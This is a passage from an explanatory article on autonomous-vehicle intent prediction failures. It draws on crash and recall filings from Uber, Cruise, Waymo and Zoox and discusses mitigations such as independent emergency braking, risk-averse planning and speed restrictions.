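Uber, which had 40 test cars of this model in Tempe, stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time.

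### What the filings leave out

These cases show that misprediction happens on public roads and takes several forms, but they don't show how often it happens. Cruise reported one such event in 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. With only one event, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 22,000 turns to 1 in 5 million. The figure also leaves out harmless wrong predictions. If the speeding car had arrived half a second later, Cruise's system would have made the same mistake, but no one would have filed a report.

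Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of stopped school buses its cars met, so the share they passed illegally can't be calculated from it. The 12 citations fell within 50 days, and NHTSA put Waymo's driving in late 2025 at about two million miles a week, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. The number of incidents also varies by source. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo about 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district alone. Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), said its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do. That may be right, but it doesn't show how often the cars misjudge intentions.

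The companies also write these reports themselves, sometimes reluctantly. In another recall, over needless hard braking, Zoox told NHTSA that it didn't think the problem was a defect but filed a report "in light of NHTSA's position".

The filings don't identify an inference method either. Uber's system, with its fixed goals for each type of road user, is the only one described in enough detail to follow step by step. In 2025, Waymo referred only to "the method for predicting the intended behavior of other agents", and Zoox only to a prediction that was too confident. Zoox's wording suggests only that its system attaches some level of confidence to its forecasts. Waymo's researchers have published the large forecasting transformers described earlier, but that isn't evidence that the robotaxis run them. No company mentioned driving style in these reports, so they aren't evidence for or against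 a style code like iPLAN's.

### A second system that can brake

One safeguard is a separate system that brakes when a collision is imminent, whatever the planner has predicted. Volvo had built the car in Tempe with automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have avoided her less often. Uber later fixed both problems and left Volvo's system on.

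A second system helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the first. Cruise also had an emergency feature, the reflexive planner, which braked in the middle of the left turn. It relied on the prediction that the other car would turn right, so it stopped the Cruise car where the other car then hit it.

Needless braking can also injure people. In April 2024, a Zoox test car in Las Vegas braked too hard for a nearby cyclist, and a motorcyclist trying to overtake ran into the back of it. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist came up quickly from behind between lanes, Zoox's software wrongly anticipated a collision and braked, and the motorcyclist hit the car. Zoox later recalled the software in 258 vehicles, according to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025). NHTSA counted four collisions to which Zoox's vehicles had contributed,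 three of them with injuries. Uber's one-second pause was meant to prevent this kind of collision. Making the system quicker to brake protects people in front of the car but adds some risk for those behind it.

### Plans that survive several futures

The planner can also choose a manoeuvre that works under more than one forecast. In *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to planners that reduce the forecast to a single future, because this discards the rare dangerous ones. Their network generates many possible futures for the surrounding vehicles, and the planner limits the average harm in the worst few, a measure called conditional value at risk.

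Suppose a planner samples 20 futures for a car creeping out of a driveway. The car pulls out in 18 of them and stops in two. Steering behind it keeps a safe distance in the 18 but falls short by 1.5 and 2.5 metres in the other two. The average shortfall over all 20 futures is 0.2 metres, which might pass a limit of half a metre. The average over the worst 10% is 2 metres, so the planner has to choose another plan, most likely braking in its lane.

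Meng and colleagues report that their planner was safer, more efficient and more comfortable than earlier ones in closed-loop tests. The method still depends on the forecasts. If the network gives a 1% probability to the other driver stopping, a set of 20 samples will miss that outcome 82% of the time, and the planner will then steer as confidently as Zoox's car did. Being cautious means the car brakes for the 18 drivers who would have pulled out as well as for the two who stop. Slowing from 45 to 35 mph for 200 metres adds about three seconds at every driveway where somebody is edging out.

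### Trusting a failing model less

A car can check its forecasts against what happens next, and such checks could have revealed a problem in at least two of these crashes. The towed pickup kept moving in a way that its body angle didn't suggest. In Tempe, the car's classification of the object kept changing, much like the unstable best-fitting policies that Galceran and colleagues treat as a warning.

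A planner that keeps a belief can build this in by adding an "unknown" type, which gives every kind of behaviour the same modest likelihood. The odd move by the driver described earlier had a likelihood of 0.001 under "aggressive" and 0.0001 under "timid". If "unknown" starts with a probability of 2% and gives the move a likelihood of 0.05, its probability after the move is about 65%. "Aggressive" then has about 32%, compared with 91% without the "unknown" type, and the car can leave the driver more room.

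The drawback is false alarms. If an ordinary driver did something odd enough to trigger the check in 1% of seconds, then with 20 vehicles in view at least one would trigger it in 18% of seconds, and the car would keep backing off. Requiring three odd seconds in a row would remove most of these alarms, but at 45 mph the car travels 60 metres in that time.

### Bounds on the worst case

The most cautious planner ignores the forecast and guards against everything the other vehicle could physically do. Two cars 1.9 metres wide, centred in adjacent 3.7-metre lanes, have 1.8 metres between them. If one can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s², it can close that gap in just under a second. A planner that had to guard against this could never drive alongside another car. In Hu and colleagues' simulations, the planner that guarded against every type of person had a related problem and usually ran out of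 time.

Engineers therefore narrow the bounds, for instance by requiring only that the probability of a collision stays below a limit. To calculate that probability, they have to assume something about how people deviate from the forecast, often that the deviations follow a bell curve. Meng and colleagues argue that such assumptions rarely hold in real traffic. A driver who goes straight on from a right-turn lane at 40 mph deviates widely from a forecast right turn.

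After crashes, operators have also limited the risk more crudely, by restricting where and how fast their cars drive. Cruise temporarily stopped making left turns across traffic. Zoox kept its cars off roads faster than 40 mph until the new software was ready. When Uber resumed testing, it limited its cars to 25 mph. Braking at 7 m/s², a car stops in about 9 metres from that speed, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph, so a late or wrong forecast does much less harm. Uber also shortened its test route from an 11-mile loop through Tempe to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters.
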